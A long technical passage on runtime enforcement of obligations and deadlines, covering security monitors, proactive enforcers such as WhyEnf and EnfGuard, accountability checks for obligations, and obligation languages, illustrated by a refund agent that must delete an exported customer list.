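A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite beginning *α* must have some continuation that meets the requirement:

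for every finite *α*, there is a *β* such that *αβ* ∈ *P*

"The agent eventually deletes every list it exports" is a liveness property, because after any finite run the agent could still delete the lists it has exported. In Alpern and Schneider's words, "no partial execution is irremediable".

Many requirements are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, the agent might have to keep the list encrypted until deleting it, which is a safety property, and eventually delete it, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so an engineer can always separate the part that a blocking monitor might enforce from the part that it can't.

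### Schneider's argument

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and halt the program if its next step would violate the policy. Reference monitors, firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems fit this description. He regarded replacing the offending step with an acceptable one as not materially different from halting, so the argument also applies to a gateway that refuses one request and lets the agent make another. It has three premises:

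1. *The monitor judges each run by itself.* It observes only the run in progress, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails regardless of other runs.
2. *The monitor cannot rely on the future.* If a finite run fails the test, the monitor must prevent it even if some continuation would put it right, because the program might stop first. The test must therefore reject every continuation of a run that it rejects.
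3. *The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.*

By the third premise, every bad run has a finite beginning that fails the test. By the second, every continuation of that beginning fails too. A policy that meets these two conditions is by definition a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

The first premise excludes some security policies. For instance, a single run does not show whether a program's output reveals a secret, because that depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different.

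### Deleting the list eventually

Suppose the company requires the agent to delete the list eventually but sets no deadline. Schneider's model includes finite runs, so the monitor must classify the run in which the agent exports the list and does nothing else.

If the monitor rejects this run, the second premise implies that it must also reject "export, delete", which complies. If it accepts the run because the deletion may still come, it must for the same reason accept "export, read", "export, read, read" and so on. The infinite run in which the agent reads records forever and never deletes the list is then a violation with no unacceptable beginning, so there is no step at which the monitor should intervene. This contradicts the third premise.

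Halting the agent would make matters worse, because the agent could then no longer delete the list. The list would remain unless somebody else deleted it.

A blocking monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that implies the original one. If the gateway refuses every export, the agent never leaves an exported list undeleted, but it also can't do any work that needs a list. A milder version would allow the export and then refuse every request except the deletion. Schneider gives a similar rule, under which a seller who has been paid may do nothing except provide the service, and he points out that the seller can comply by doing nothing. The agent could likewise leave the list undeleted and make no further requests.

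### Deleting the list within 24 hours

Most obligations in practice have deadlines. *On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) leaves liveness properties out of its formal language for data protection because privacy rules generally set a time limit.

"The agent deletes the list within 24 hours" is a safety property. The agent exported the list at 09:30, so if the list still exists after 09:30 the next day, the agent has broken the rule, and deleting the list later can't undo the breach. Being a safety property isn't enough to make the rule enforceable by a blocking monitor. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but he also pointed out that it cannot enforce every safety property.

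His counterexample is a rule that nobody may have to wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before it exceeded the limit. The refund company could likewise require the agent to delete the list within its next 50 actions. If the list still existed after 49 actions, the gateway would refuse any 50th action except the deletion, and the agent would never break the rule as written. But the customers' data would stay on the disk for as long as the agent remained idle.

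*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built this limit into the theory. It divides events into *controllable* ones, such as a refund request, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, such as a tick of the clock, which it can't. The paper also requires that the monitor never stop a compliant run, which rules out the trivial solution of refusing every export.

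Suppose the clock ticks once an hour after the export, and the policy allows at most 24 ticks before the deletion. The argument then runs as follows:

1. After 24 ticks, the run still complies, because the agent can delete the list before the next tick. The monitor must accept it.
2. The monitor can't prevent the next tick, so it must also accept the run with 25 ticks.
3. The run with 25 ticks violates the policy.

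No monitor can meet all these demands. Basin and colleagues proved that a policy is enforceable exactly when every violation becomes irreparable at a controllable event, a program can decide whether a finite run can still be extended into a compliant one, and the system complies at the start. A rule that blocks logins for three minutes after a failure meets all three conditions, although it also involves time. The monitor can't prevent the failure or make time pass faster, but only a login can break the rule, and the monitor can refuse logins.

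A program can check whether a policy written as a finite-state machine is enforceable. It looks for a point at which an event outside the monitor's control could turn a compliant run into a violation. The check is PSPACE-hard, so it can take a great deal of computation. If the machine also has an unlimited stack, no program can give the right answer in every case.

### Detection, prevention and causation

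The deadline helps distinguish three abilities a monitor may have. A monitor can *detect* a violation if it can recognize, after finitely many events, that one has occurred. It can *prevent* a violation by blocking if it controls the event that would complete the violation. It can *cause* an action if it can perform the action itself or make the system do so. The table applies these distinctions to the refund agent, assuming the gateway can reach the storage that holds the list.

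| Requirement | Can the gateway detect a violation? | Can it prevent one by blocking? | Can it prevent one by causing an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the remaining budget | Yes, at once | Yes, by refusing the refund | Not needed |
| Eventually delete the exported list | No, since the agent may still delete it | Only by refusing the export | Yes, by deleting the list |
| Delete the exported list within 24 hours | Yes, when the deadline passes | Only by refusing the export | Yes, by deleting the list in time |
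| Notify a supervisor within 1 hour of a refund of $200 or more | Yes, when the deadline passes | Only by refusing the refund | Yes, by sending the message in time |

Adding a deadline to the deletion rule makes a violation detectable, but a blocking monitor still cannot enforce the rule. Detection is useful because a person who learns at 09:31 that the list exists can delete it then. Without a deadline, nobody would ever have grounds to raise an alarm.

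### Why pre-obligations and ongoing obligations escape the problem

The UCON_ABC monitor only permits, denies and revokes access, but it can enforce obligations because it treats each one as a restriction on another event that the system controls. With a pre-obligation to accept a licence, the system can always refuse access until the user accepts. With an ongoing obligation to keep an advertisement window open, the service can end the connection when the user closes the window.

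Neither rule makes anybody accept a licence or watch an advertisement. A user who declines goes without the service, and the provider has no reason to care whether she accepts a licence for something she never uses. But the refund company wants the list deleted whatever the agent does next, and after the export the company has no further use to withhold until the list is deleted.

An ongoing obligation with its own timetable falls between these cases. If a user must click on an advertisement every 30 minutes, the service can't prevent her from missing a click and can only limit how long she stays connected afterwards.

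*Maris* (2025) enforces privacy policies on groups of cooperating AI agents, and its policy language also has temporal operators only for the past. A policy can require an event to have occurred in the 10 minutes before an agent sends data, which makes the event a timed pre-obligation, but it cannot require the recipient to delete the data the next day.

### Making later access depend on the duty

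A monitor can withhold something else that whoever has the obligation will want. For example, the company could refuse the agent further refunds while a notification is overdue, using an attribute like the one described earlier. This rule works like the ban on logins after a failure: the gateway can only observe that the deadline has passed, but it can then block refunds because it controls them.

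The gateway can enforce this penalty without exception, but the supervisor may still never receive the notification, and the penalty also affects customers waiting for refunds. Hilty and colleagues suggest sanctions beyond refusing requests, such as a lower trust rating, a reduced level of service or legal action. These affect people and companies that have something to lose. For example, a company that hires an outside firm to run its refund agent could hold back part of the fee until the firm has deleted the list.

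### Monitors that insert actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can change the run as well as stop it. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker described monitors that insert actions into a run or suppress single actions without ending the program. They showed that such monitors enforce every policy in Schneider's class and others outside it. An *edit automaton* can both insert and suppress actions.

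One way an edit automaton could enforce the deletion rule is to insert the deletion itself. But it can act only when the agent attempts an action. If it deletes the list right after the export, the agent can't use the list. If it waits for a request after the task closes at 11:00 and the agent makes none, it never deletes the list.

The second way is to hold the export back. The automaton stores the export until the agent requests the deletion, then carries out both together. Every run that reaches the outside world satisfies the rule, even without a deadline, but the agent never has the list while it needs it. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, call such buffering unrealistic and note that later models dropped it. Holding back actions can work for a batch of outgoing messages, but not for an agent that must see the result of one action before choosing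 the next.

### Replacing a duty that the monitor cannot observe

Inserting a deletion also requires access to the data. If the agent has sent the list to a contractor, the gateway can neither delete the contractor's copy nor check whether the contractor has deleted it. Hilty and colleagues call an obligation *observable* if it concerns only the monitor's own state and actions or messages that reach the monitor. A duty to pay a fee to the monitor's owner is observable, unlike a duty to delete data on another machine.

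They propose three ways to replace an unobservable obligation with requirements that the monitor can check:

- The data provider reserves the right to obtain evidence, for example by ordering an audit.
- The recipient undertakes to deliver evidence, once or at regular intervals.
- The provider releases the data only into an environment that restricts what the recipient can do with it, as digital rights management does.

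The worked example uses the first method. Government agency A gives agency B a citizen's record, which B must delete within 90 days. Before releasing the record, A requires B to accept an audit and a penalty. On day 90, A may ask a trusted auditor to check whether B has deleted the record. The auditor reports any violation the next day, and A penalizes B the day after that. A can now observe or perform every step.

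The replacement is weaker than the original duty. The original rule requires B to delete the record by day 90. The new rule requires A to penalize B by day 120 if B misses that deadline, and A can do so every time only if it orders an audit in every case in which B has broken the rule. Hilty and colleagues accept that random audits work only if the possibility of a penalty deters B. If A audits one case in ten and B cares only about its expected gain, the penalty must be more than ten times what B gains by keeping the record.

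The method also assumes that the auditor can establish that B has kept no copy. An auditor can show that a copy exists by finding it, but a report that B has none is wrong if B has hidden even one. Evidence that B supplies has the same problem. Hilty and colleagues add that both evidence-based methods might be difficult to apply to a ban on passing data on, because A might not be able to audit every organization that could have received the data.

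### Acting before the deadline

Where the monitor can reach the data, it must also be able to act when the agent does nothing. *Proactive enforcement* lets the monitor, which researchers in this field call an *enforcer*, issue commands at any time instead of only in response to an event. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) describes an earlier tool that could cause and suppress actions, but only in response to events. WhyEnf, which Hublet, Lima and colleagues presented in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), was the first proactive enforcer for policies that refer to particular people and pieces of data.

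WhyEnf divides events into those it can cause, those it can suppress and those it can only observe. In a data-protection system, for example, it might be able to delete data and prevent its use, but only observe that a person has given consent or asked for deletion. It interacts with the system in three ways:

- Before the system performs an action that the enforcer can suppress, the enforcer may suppress it or cause other actions.
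- After an action that the enforcer can only observe, it may cause further actions in response.
- Before each tick of the clock, it may cause actions even if the system has done nothing.

The third kind of interaction makes deadlines enforceable. The enforcer still can't stop the clock, but it can perform the required action before the clock moves on. In the notation of the previous section, with time in hours, the refund company's rule for every list *x* is:

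□(∀*x*. export(*x*) → ◇[0,24] delete(*x*))

The interval after ◇ requires the deletion within 24 hours after the export. EnfGuard, the successor to WhyEnf that Hublet and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps a queue of such duties with their deadlines. At 09:30 it adds the duty to delete the agent's list. If the agent deletes the list at 15:00, EnfGuard removes the duty and takes no action. If the list still exists just before the deadline, EnfGuard issues a command to delete it.

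The precision depends on how often the clock ticks. With hourly ticks, a list could remain for almost 25 hours, because the enforcer treats the whole of hour 24 as permitted. With a tick every minute, the excess would be less than a minute.

A rule of the form "if *A* happens, *B* must happen" is enforceable only if the enforcer can suppress *A* or cause *B*. For the list, this means refusing the export or causing the deletion. If the enforcer is to cause *B* later, the rule must set a finite deadline, since an enforcer that waits as long as it is allowed would otherwise wait forever. The enforcer must also be able to identify what to act on, such as the name of the exported list, from events that have already happened. Whether an arbitrary policy in this logic is enforceable is undecidable, so both tools accept only policies whose enforceability can be guaranteed by syntactic checks.

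### Speed and coverage

An enforcer that acts at the last moment must finish before the next tick. Hublet and colleagues require the interval *t* between ticks to satisfy:

*t* > *s* + 2*c* + *e*

Here *s* is the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, *c* is the longest one-way communication delay, and *e* is the longest time the enforcer takes to decide. If these are 40, 10 and 20 milliseconds, the interval must exceed 80 milliseconds. A rule with a 24-hour deadline can use a much slower clock, but a rule that requires an industrial machine to react within a tenth of a second leaves little margin.

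WhyEnf's developers tested it on policies from an earlier study of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One policy allows the use of personal data only after the person has consented or the organization has claimed another legal ground, and WhyEnf enforces it by suppressing the use. Another requires deletion within 30 days of a request, and WhyEnf enforces it by causing the deletion. The developers report that WhyEnf ran in real time with modest overhead and enforced every policy from the study that could be monitored.

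EnfGuard adds counting, averages and other calculations to the policy language. One of its policies requires an alert when the number of unexpected server restarts in a data centre within 30 minutes is high enough to be a statistical outlier. On six benchmarks, EnfGuard handled maximum rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second and ran up to 30 times faster than earlier tools. A refund gateway would rarely approach even 1,000 events per second. The benchmarks combine real and synthetic policies and logs, so they show that the enforcer can decide quickly enough, but not that a live system would carry out its commands.

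### What the enforcer has to control

The guarantee concerns events in a model, and somebody has to connect these to a real system. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the job of the developers, who must ensure that the system's concrete actions report the right events and that the enforcer's commands produce the right changes. Schneider noted the same difficulty in 2000. A rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send one. For the refund agent, "delete" must cover every copy of the list, including any the agent has saved in its notes. If the enforcer deletes only the original file, it records the duty as fulfilled although the data remains.

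The enforcer must also have permission to delete the list, and the storage system must be working at the deadline. The company can reduce the risk from a storage failure by setting the enforcer's deadline at 23 hours, which leaves an hour to retry if the first attempt fails. Automatic deletion is also a problem when somebody still needs the list, because the enforcer can't undo it. Warning the supervisor beforehand would give her time to save any results.

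Even with these powers, an enforcer can perform only duties that do not depend on who performs them. It can delete the list or notify the supervisor just as well as the agent can. But if the company also required the agent's human operator to review each large refund and explain why it was correct, the enforcer could not do this for her, though it could send reminders, detect that the explanation was late and block further refunds.

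## Whether obligations can be met, and who is at fault when they are not

Both an enforcer and the refund agent need permission to delete the exported list. Suppose the company's task system revokes all of an agent's rights when its task closes. The agent exported the list at 09:30 and must delete it by 09:30 the next day, but the supervisor closes the task at 11:00. If the agent tries to delete the list at 11:05, the gateway blocks the attempt, even though the company's rules still require the deletion.

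Each rule is sensible on its own, since revoking the agent's rights limits the damage it could do later and deleting the list protects the customers. A monitor that checks one request at a time would let the agent take on the duty at 09:30, and the conflict would become apparent only when the agent tried to delete the list.

Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006), in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations*, studied how a system can find such conflicts in advance. They accept that a system can't force people to fulfil their obligations, but argue that it shouldn't assign an obligation that a diligent person couldn't fulfil.

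### An obligation as a contract

In their model, an obligation consists of a subject, an action, the objects of the action and a time window in which the subject must act. For the agent *a* and the exported list *x*, it is:

obl(*a*, delete, *x*, [09:30, 09:30 next day])

The state of the system consists of the current time, the subjects and objects, their permissions and the pending obligations. The set of pending obligations is the record of outstanding duties that UCON_ABC lacks. Each policy rule names an action, the condition for allowing it and the obligations it creates:

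export(*a*, *x*) ← export ∈ rights(*a*) : {obl(*a*, delete, *x*, [now, now + 24 hours])}

delete(*a*, *x*) ← delete ∈ rights(*a*) : ∅

An agent with the right to export may do so under the first rule, but must then delete the list within 24 hours. The second rule requires the agent to have the right to delete, and deleting the list creates no further obligation.

When the agent asks to export a list, the monitor has to decide whether the agent will be able to delete it. If the monitor refused whenever the agent might lose the right to delete, it would refuse every export, because an administrator can always revoke a right. The monitor could instead allow the export whenever the agent might have the right in time. Irwin and colleagues object that a mailroom employee could then take on a duty that only the chief executive can perform, because the board might make him chief executive within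 the next five minutes.

One solution is to assume that everybody fulfils their pending obligations and that nobody does anything else. The monitor checks voluntary actions separately, when somebody requests them. A state is *accountable* if, under this assumption, everybody will have the permissions their obligations require. In an accountable state, the first obligation to fail can do so only because its bearer was not diligent.

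Accountability has two main forms. In a *strongly accountable* state, the bearer can perform the action at any moment in the window. In a *weakly accountable* state, the bearer may lack permission for part of the window but will have it at the deadline. Irwin and colleagues recommend the strong form for a company with flexible working hours, because the system has no information about when an employee will be free to act. The weak form might be enough at a military base, where people are available at their scheduled times.

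### Three obligations on a timeline

Suppose the agent asks to export the list at 09:30, when it has the right to delete files. Two obligations are already pending, and the export would add a third.

| Obligation | Window | Effect on the agent's right to delete |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor revokes the agent's rights | 11:00 to 12:00 | Removes it |
| An administrator gives the agent the right to delete its own files | 13:00 to 14:00 | Restores it |
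| The agent deletes the list | 09:30 to 09:30 the next day | Needs it |

To test for strong accountability, the monitor checks whether the agent is certain to have the right throughout the third window. For a single permission, the algorithm of Irwin and colleagues works like this:

1. Look for a pending revocation whose window overlaps the new obligation's window. If there is one, the permission is not guaranteed.
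2. If there is none and the subject has the permission now, find the last revocation due before the new window opens. The permission is guaranteed if there is no such revocation, or if somebody must grant the permission again after it and before the window opens.
3. If the subject doesn't have the permission now, find the grants due before the window opens and take the one whose own window starts last. The permission is guaranteed only if such a grant exists and no revocation could happen between the start of its window and the end of the new obligation's window.
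4. If the new obligation itself grants or revokes a permission, repeat the test for every obligation this could affect.

The export fails at step 1 because the supervisor's window lies inside the agent's. If the agent tried to delete the list at 12:30, the gateway would refuse, even though everyone had acted on time. The state would still be weakly accountable, because by 09:30 the next day the supervisor will have revoked the right and the administrator will have restored it, necessarily in that order.

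The order of the grant and the revocation matters. If the administrator's window opened at 11:30, she could grant the right at 11:30 and the supervisor could revoke it at 12:00. The agent would then have no right to delete at the deadline, and the state would not even be weakly accountable.

The simplest repair is for the supervisor to revoke the other rights at 11:00 as planned but keep the right to delete in place until last, revoking it, say, between 10:00 and 11:00 the next day. No revocation then overlaps or precedes the agent's window, so the test succeeds at step 2 and the administrator has nothing to restore. Alternatively, the agent's window could open at 15:00, after the administrator has restored the right. But a deletion at 10:00 would then not count as fulfilling the obligation, so the agent would have a reason to keep the list longer.

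Testing one permission at a time can reject an acceptable state if the policy contains an "or". Suppose the agent may delete the list if it has either an "owner" right or a "cleanup" right. One pending obligation replaces the first right with the second, another does the reverse, and their windows overlap. Neither right is guaranteed, but the agent will always have one of them. Winsborough, Irwin and Yu acknowledge in *Obligations that Require and Affect Authorizations* that the algorithm Irwin and colleagues first published missed such cases. The corrected version also checks whether any order of events would leave the agent with none of the alternatives.

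### How hard the check is

Accountability is undecidable when the policy is unrestricted. Irwin and colleagues prove this with a Turing machine, much as Zhang and colleagues did for the safety problem. Each step of the machine creates an obligation to take the next one, and if the machine halts, somebody is left with an obligation they cannot fulfil. The starting state is therefore accountable only if the machine never halts.

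The check becomes easy under three conditions:

- Fulfilling an obligation never creates another obligation.
- Once the system allows a subject to perform an action, it always will.
- The order of two permitted actions doesn't affect the result.

Under these conditions, for *n* pending obligations and *m* policy rules, checking weak accountability takes time proportional to *nm*, and checking strong accountability takes time proportional to *n*²*m*. The weak check tests whether each action would be allowed at its deadline if everyone acted at the last moment. Dropping any one of the conditions makes the general problem *co-NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula can never be true. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for such problems.

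The second condition excludes revocation, so these results don't cover the refund agent. Irwin and colleagues therefore studied systems that store permissions in an access matrix and let people revoke them. If obligations create no further obligations, checking strong accountability takes time proportional to at most *n*⁴*m*², where *m* is now the size of the policy. But checking weak accountability is co-NP-hard.

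Weak accountability is harder to check than strong accountability, even though it guarantees less. In a strongly accountable state, an obligation can't overlap with one it depends on, so the program can check overlapping obligations in any order. In a weakly accountable state, dependent obligations may overlap, and a bearer who lacks permission has to wait for somebody else to act. Some orders are therefore impossible, and the program has to identify them.

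### Refusing actions that would break a duty

Whether a monitor can run this check on every request depends on its speed in practice. *Practical User Obligation Systems That Affect and Depend on Authorizations* (Pontual, 2011) measures that speed. Pontual's monitor refuses a voluntary action if it would remove a permission that somebody needs for a pending obligation, create an obligation that its bearer won't have permission to fulfil, or create an obligation that interferes with another one. In the refund example, the monitor would stop the supervisor from revoking the right to delete at 11:00.

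Pontual used a faster algorithm for strong accountability. The algorithm keeps the obligations in a search tree ordered by time. He tested it with 1,000 users and 100,000 pending obligations.

| What the monitor checks | Permissions assigned through roles | Permissions in an access matrix |
|---|---|---|
| One new obligation | 5 to 7 milliseconds | 70 to 90 milliseconds |
| The whole set | About 55 milliseconds | About 350 milliseconds |

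These times are short enough for most gateways. But Pontual built the large sets by copying groups of 50 handwritten obligations for different users, so these sets don't test long chains of obligations across an organization.

Weak accountability took longer to check than strong accountability. For 30,000 obligations, the two special-purpose algorithms for weak accountability took about 2 and 5 seconds, whereas the strong check took 0.05 seconds. Heavy overlap between obligations was a greater obstacle than their number. One of the two algorithms couldn't finish within an hour for 100 obligations when 19% of the pairs overlapped. The other, which uses the fact that unrelated obligations can't affect each other, finished in less than a millisecond.

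Refusal can also be the wrong response. If the supervisor closes the task because the agent is paying refunds to the wrong people, she needs to revoke its rights immediately. Pontual accepts that administrators must sometimes be able to override the monitor, for instance when an employee leaves. He describes how they can make the state accountable again by removing obligations, rescheduling them, reassigning them to other people or adding new ones.

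Removing obligations always restores accountability, but it can leave necessary work undone. Suppose the supervisor revokes the agent's rights on time and the administrator then fails to restore the right to delete. The agent's duty to delete the list depends on that grant, so the administrator would have to remove both obligations. Pontual proves that the remaining state is accountable, but the list is still on the disk and nobody has a duty to delete it. Reassigning the deletion to the supervisor would protect the customers if she has the right to delete the list.

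Pontual also tested a planning program, designed by Irwin, that looks for extra steps that would make a refused action acceptable. For the supervisor, a plan might first give somebody else the right and the duty to delete the list. Anyone given a task in the plan has to agree to it. All 403 trials had a solution, and the program found a plan in 385 of them. With 160 pending obligations and 10 desired actions, it took two and a half to five minutes, which would be acceptable for reorganizing a project but not for an emergency.

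### Obligations that create further obligations

Fulfilling one obligation can create another, which Irwin and colleagues call *cascading*. In their conference example, a reviewer who receives a paper must submit a review, and submitting it obliges her to join the discussion and vote. The refund company might require the agent to report to a data protection officer within an hour of deleting the list.

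The agent could delete the list at any time in a 24-hour window, so the hour for the report could fall anywhere in a 25-hour period. To guarantee strong accountability, the company would have to let the agent send reports throughout that period. Each further step in the chain would make the period longer. If several rules allow the same action but create different obligations, the monitor also has to check every combination of rules. A cycle of rules could keep creating obligations forever.

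Pontual proves that checking strong accountability with unrestricted cascading is NP-hard, so again nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. He therefore restricts the policies to simple cascades, in which only one rule allows each action, the rules contain no cycles, and the time for a new obligation depends on the deadline of the previous one. For the refund agent, the report would be due between 09:30 and 10:30 the next day, no matter when the agent deleted the list. He also allows obligations that repeat at fixed intervals, such as a weekly inspection of a log. With these restrictions, the check took less than a tenth of a second, even for very large sets.

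The simplification can delay useful information. If the agent deletes the list at 10:00, the officer may not hear about it for nearly a day.

### Several failures and one responsible person

If a single obligation fails in an accountable state, the person who should have fulfilled it is at fault. When several fail, somebody has to work out which failures caused the others. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2008) argue in *Assigning responsibility for failed obligations* that an organization needs to establish fault accurately to respond appropriately.

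Winsborough and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a manager, Carol, who must submit a situation report to her boss. Her employees Alice and Bob are each obliged to prepare one, but neither does, so Carol has nothing to submit. Either employee could have prevented her failure, and nothing in the pending obligations makes one more to blame than the other. But Alice's main job may be to prepare such reports, while Bob was to write one only as a training exercise. Or Alice may have had a family emergency, and Bob may have promised to do the work.

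A program can't recover these facts afterwards from the dependencies between obligations. The proposed solution is to record who is responsible as the obligations arise, according to a policy the organization chooses. For instance, if several obligations could each give Carol what she needs, the policy might assign responsibility to whichever one the system created first. Any such policy must hold a person responsible if Carol can't succeed unless that person acts, and must not hold anyone responsible whose obligations can't affect hers. A responsible person isn't necessarily at fault, since they may have had a good reason for not acting.

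In the refund example, suppose the administrator and the supervisor each have a duty to restore the agent's right to delete, and neither restores it. The agent is not at fault for keeping the list, because it lacked permission to delete it. If the company had recorded that the administrator was responsible and the supervisor was only a backup, the investigation would start with the administrator. Dividing the blame equally could encourage each to leave the work to the other.

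### Provisions, obligations and compensation

Bettini, Jajodia, Wang and Wijesekera approached obligations differently in work published in 2002 and 2003, which Irwin and colleagues summarize. When more than one rule allows the same request, each may carry different *provisions*, due before access, and obligations, due after it. Bettini and colleagues' system chooses among the rules to minimize what the user has to do.

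For example, the company might allow an export under either of two rules. One requires a supervisor's approval beforehand, and the other requires the agent to delete the list within 24 hours and report the deletion. A system that selects the rule with the fewest actions would choose the first. Approval is also easier to enforce, because it is a pre-obligation. But approval doesn't remove the list after the export, so the company would first have to decide whether the two rules protect customers equally well.

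Bettini and colleagues assumed that the actions in provisions and obligations need no permission. Every state is then accountable, because nobody can lack the permission to fulfil an obligation. The assumption is reasonable for paying a fee, but not for deleting a file from a protected server.

Their later work added rules for monitoring obligations and dealing with violations. If the agent missed its deadline, for instance, such a rule might require the supervisor to delete the list and inform the customers. An obligation that compensates for the violation of another is called a *reparation*. It needs the same check as the original obligation, because it will fail too if the supervisor has no right to delete the list either.

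### When the bearer is a program

Accountability was designed for people, who can be diligent or negligent. A person who fails to fulfil an obligation may lose her colleagues' trust or break a contract, which gives her a reason to act. A software process has no such reason unless its developers build one in, and it can't act if it isn't running. Suppose the agent keeps its right to delete the list, but its session crashes at 11:00 and nobody restarts it. The state is strongly accountable, so by definition the agent is at fault. Finding the agent at fault doesn't delete the list or establish who should have restarted the session.

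Pontual calls a pending obligation *available* only if the permission, the user and the resources it requires are available throughout its time window. His methods guarantee that the permission will be available, but he leaves the user and the resources to future work. When a session crashes, the user is missing, and only the system's owner can supply one.

Irwin and colleagues mention a third form of accountability that might suit programs, but they don't develop it. It guarantees only that the bearer will have permission at some moment in the window. A person might miss that moment, but a program can keep trying. However, a program that tries every 10 minutes may never succeed if it has permission for only five. The owner would have to keep the permission in place for longer than the interval between attempts, and keep the program running.

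If the refund agent delegates deletion of the list to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs the right to delete it, and the company needs a record of who now has the duty. Without that record, the company faces the same uncertainty as with Alice and Bob. The gateway could treat the request as a reassignment and accept it only if the sub-agent will have the right and will still exist at the deadline. Until the gateway accepts it, the duty should stay with the original agent, and a named person should remain responsible for both agents.

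Breaux, Antón and colleagues (2005) connect permissions and obligations through the ownership of resources. Under that approach, whoever owns the customer data could be responsible for the list, even after every session involved in the export has ended. Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, in *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, use "accountability" in another sense. Their system doesn't actively enforce its policies, but an authority may audit agents and require them to justify their actions. A process can't justify its actions after it has ended, so its owner would have to keep enough evidence to justify them.

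The refund company can't rely on the agent's diligence, so it has to provide what the agent needs to fulfill its duty to delete the list. It should keep the agent's right to delete the list in force until the agent has done so, store the duty outside the session, and make sure a process is running well before the deadline. It should also name a person who will receive a warning while there is still time to act, and who has the right to delete the list herself. If she ignores the warning, blaming her is meaningful, because she knew about the duty and could have fulfilled it.

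## Languages for obligations with deadlines and reparations

To store the refund agent's duties and warn somebody before a deadline, the company has to write each duty in a form that a program can evaluate. "The agent must delete an exported list within 24 hours" looks complete, since it gives a trigger (the export), a bearer (the agent), an action and a deadline. But it leaves several questions open:

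- *Does the duty survive its deadline?* A late deletion still protects the customers, so this duty should persist. A duty to remind a customer of an appointment should lapse when the appointment is over.
- *Must the bearer act once or comply throughout?* Deleting the list is an *achievement obligation*, which a single action fulfils. Keeping the list encrypted is a *maintenance obligation*, which a single lapse violates.
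- *Does early action count?* The agent might notify the supervisor at 09:15 of a refund it will pay at 09:20. If the company accepts this, the obligation is *pre-emptive*.
- *Can somebody waive the duty?* Akaichi and Kirrane call a waiver a *dispensation*. The company might need one if investigators ask to see the list.
- *What follows a violation?* The agent might owe a reparation, or somebody else might have to step in.

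The names for the types of obligation come from the work of Guido Governatori and his colleagues on contracts and business regulations.

### The Obligation Specification Language

Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues (2007), in *A Policy Language for Distributed Usage Control*, based their Obligation Specification Language (OSL) on interviews with public administrations, data protection officers, health care providers, military organizations and companies. They found two kinds of rule. A *usage restriction* forbids a use in some circumstances, and an *action requirement* demands an action. "Notify the owner before each use" sounds like an action requirement but is a usage restriction, because it only forbids using the data without prior notice. "Notify the owner after each use" is an action requirement.

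OSL policies describe a *trace*, which lists the events that happen at each step of a clock. The main operators are:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| after(*n*, *φ*) | *φ* is true *n* steps from now |
| within(*n*, *φ*) | *φ* is true at least once in *n* steps, counting the present one |
| during(*n*, *φ*) | *φ* is true at every one of those *n* steps |
| until(*φ*, *ψ*) | *φ* stays true until *ψ* becomes true, which may never happen |
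| repmax(*n*, *e*) | Event *e* happens at most *n* times |
| repuntil(*n*, *e*, *ψ*) | Event *e* happens at most *n* times before *ψ* becomes true |

With steps of one hour, the deletion rule is:

always(implies(Efst(export), within(24, Efst(delete))))

Efst refers to the start of an event, and Eall to every step during which the event continues, so the same operator can count uses or measure time. For example, repmax(5, Efst(play)) allows five plays of a film, and repmax(5, Eall(play)) allows five hours of playing in total, even on different devices. Other operators list the only permitted uses of an object and forbid the rest, which is shorter than listing every prohibition.

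OSL has no operator for reparations. Hilty and colleagues leave penalties to the monitor, which can trigger one when it detects a violation. A policy writer could try to express a reparation with "or":

or(within(24, delete), and(within(48, notify), within(48, delete)))

But under this formula, an agent that notified the data owner on the first day and deleted the list on the second would comply just as well as one that deleted the list on time. The company wants deletion within 24 hours and accepts the alternative only as reparation for missing that deadline.

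### Why standard deontic logic fails after a violation

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. In its standard form, O(*p*) means that *p* is true in every ideal world, where everybody fulfils every duty. This causes trouble when a duty arises from the violation of another. Let *d* mean that the agent deletes the list on time, and *n* that it reports a missed deadline to the data owner. Four statements describe an ordinary failure:

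1. O(*d*): the agent ought to delete the list on time.
2. O(*d* → ¬*n*): it ought to be that if the agent deletes the list on time, it does not report a missed deadline.
3. ¬*d* → O(*n*): if the agent does not delete the list on time, it ought to report this.
4. ¬*d*: the agent does not delete the list on time.

Statements 1 and 2 imply O(¬*n*), while statements 3 and 4 imply O(*n*). The logic rules out contradictory obligations, so the four statements are inconsistent. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm published the original version of this puzzle, in which a man ought to help his neighbours and, if he is coming, ought to tell them.

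Rewriting statement 3 as O(¬*d* → *n*) removes the contradiction but makes the statement useless. The agent deletes the list on time in every ideal world, so "if the agent does not delete the list on time, it reports this" is true there whatever *n* means. The same reasoning would prove that an agent that misses the deadline ought to export the list again. The logic only separates ideal worlds from non-ideal ones, but expressing a reparation requires ranking the non-ideal worlds.

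### Chains of reparations

In 2006, Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced the operator ⊗ to express reparations. The expression *a* ⊗ *b* means that *a* is obligatory and that *b* becomes obligatory as reparation once the bearer violates *a*. Unlike "or", the operator depends on the order of *a* and *b*.

Suppose that the refund job lasts all week and that the company adopts this chain for lists exported by the agent:

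- The agent must delete the list within 24 hours.
- Failing that, it must notify the data owner and delete the list within 48 hours of the export.
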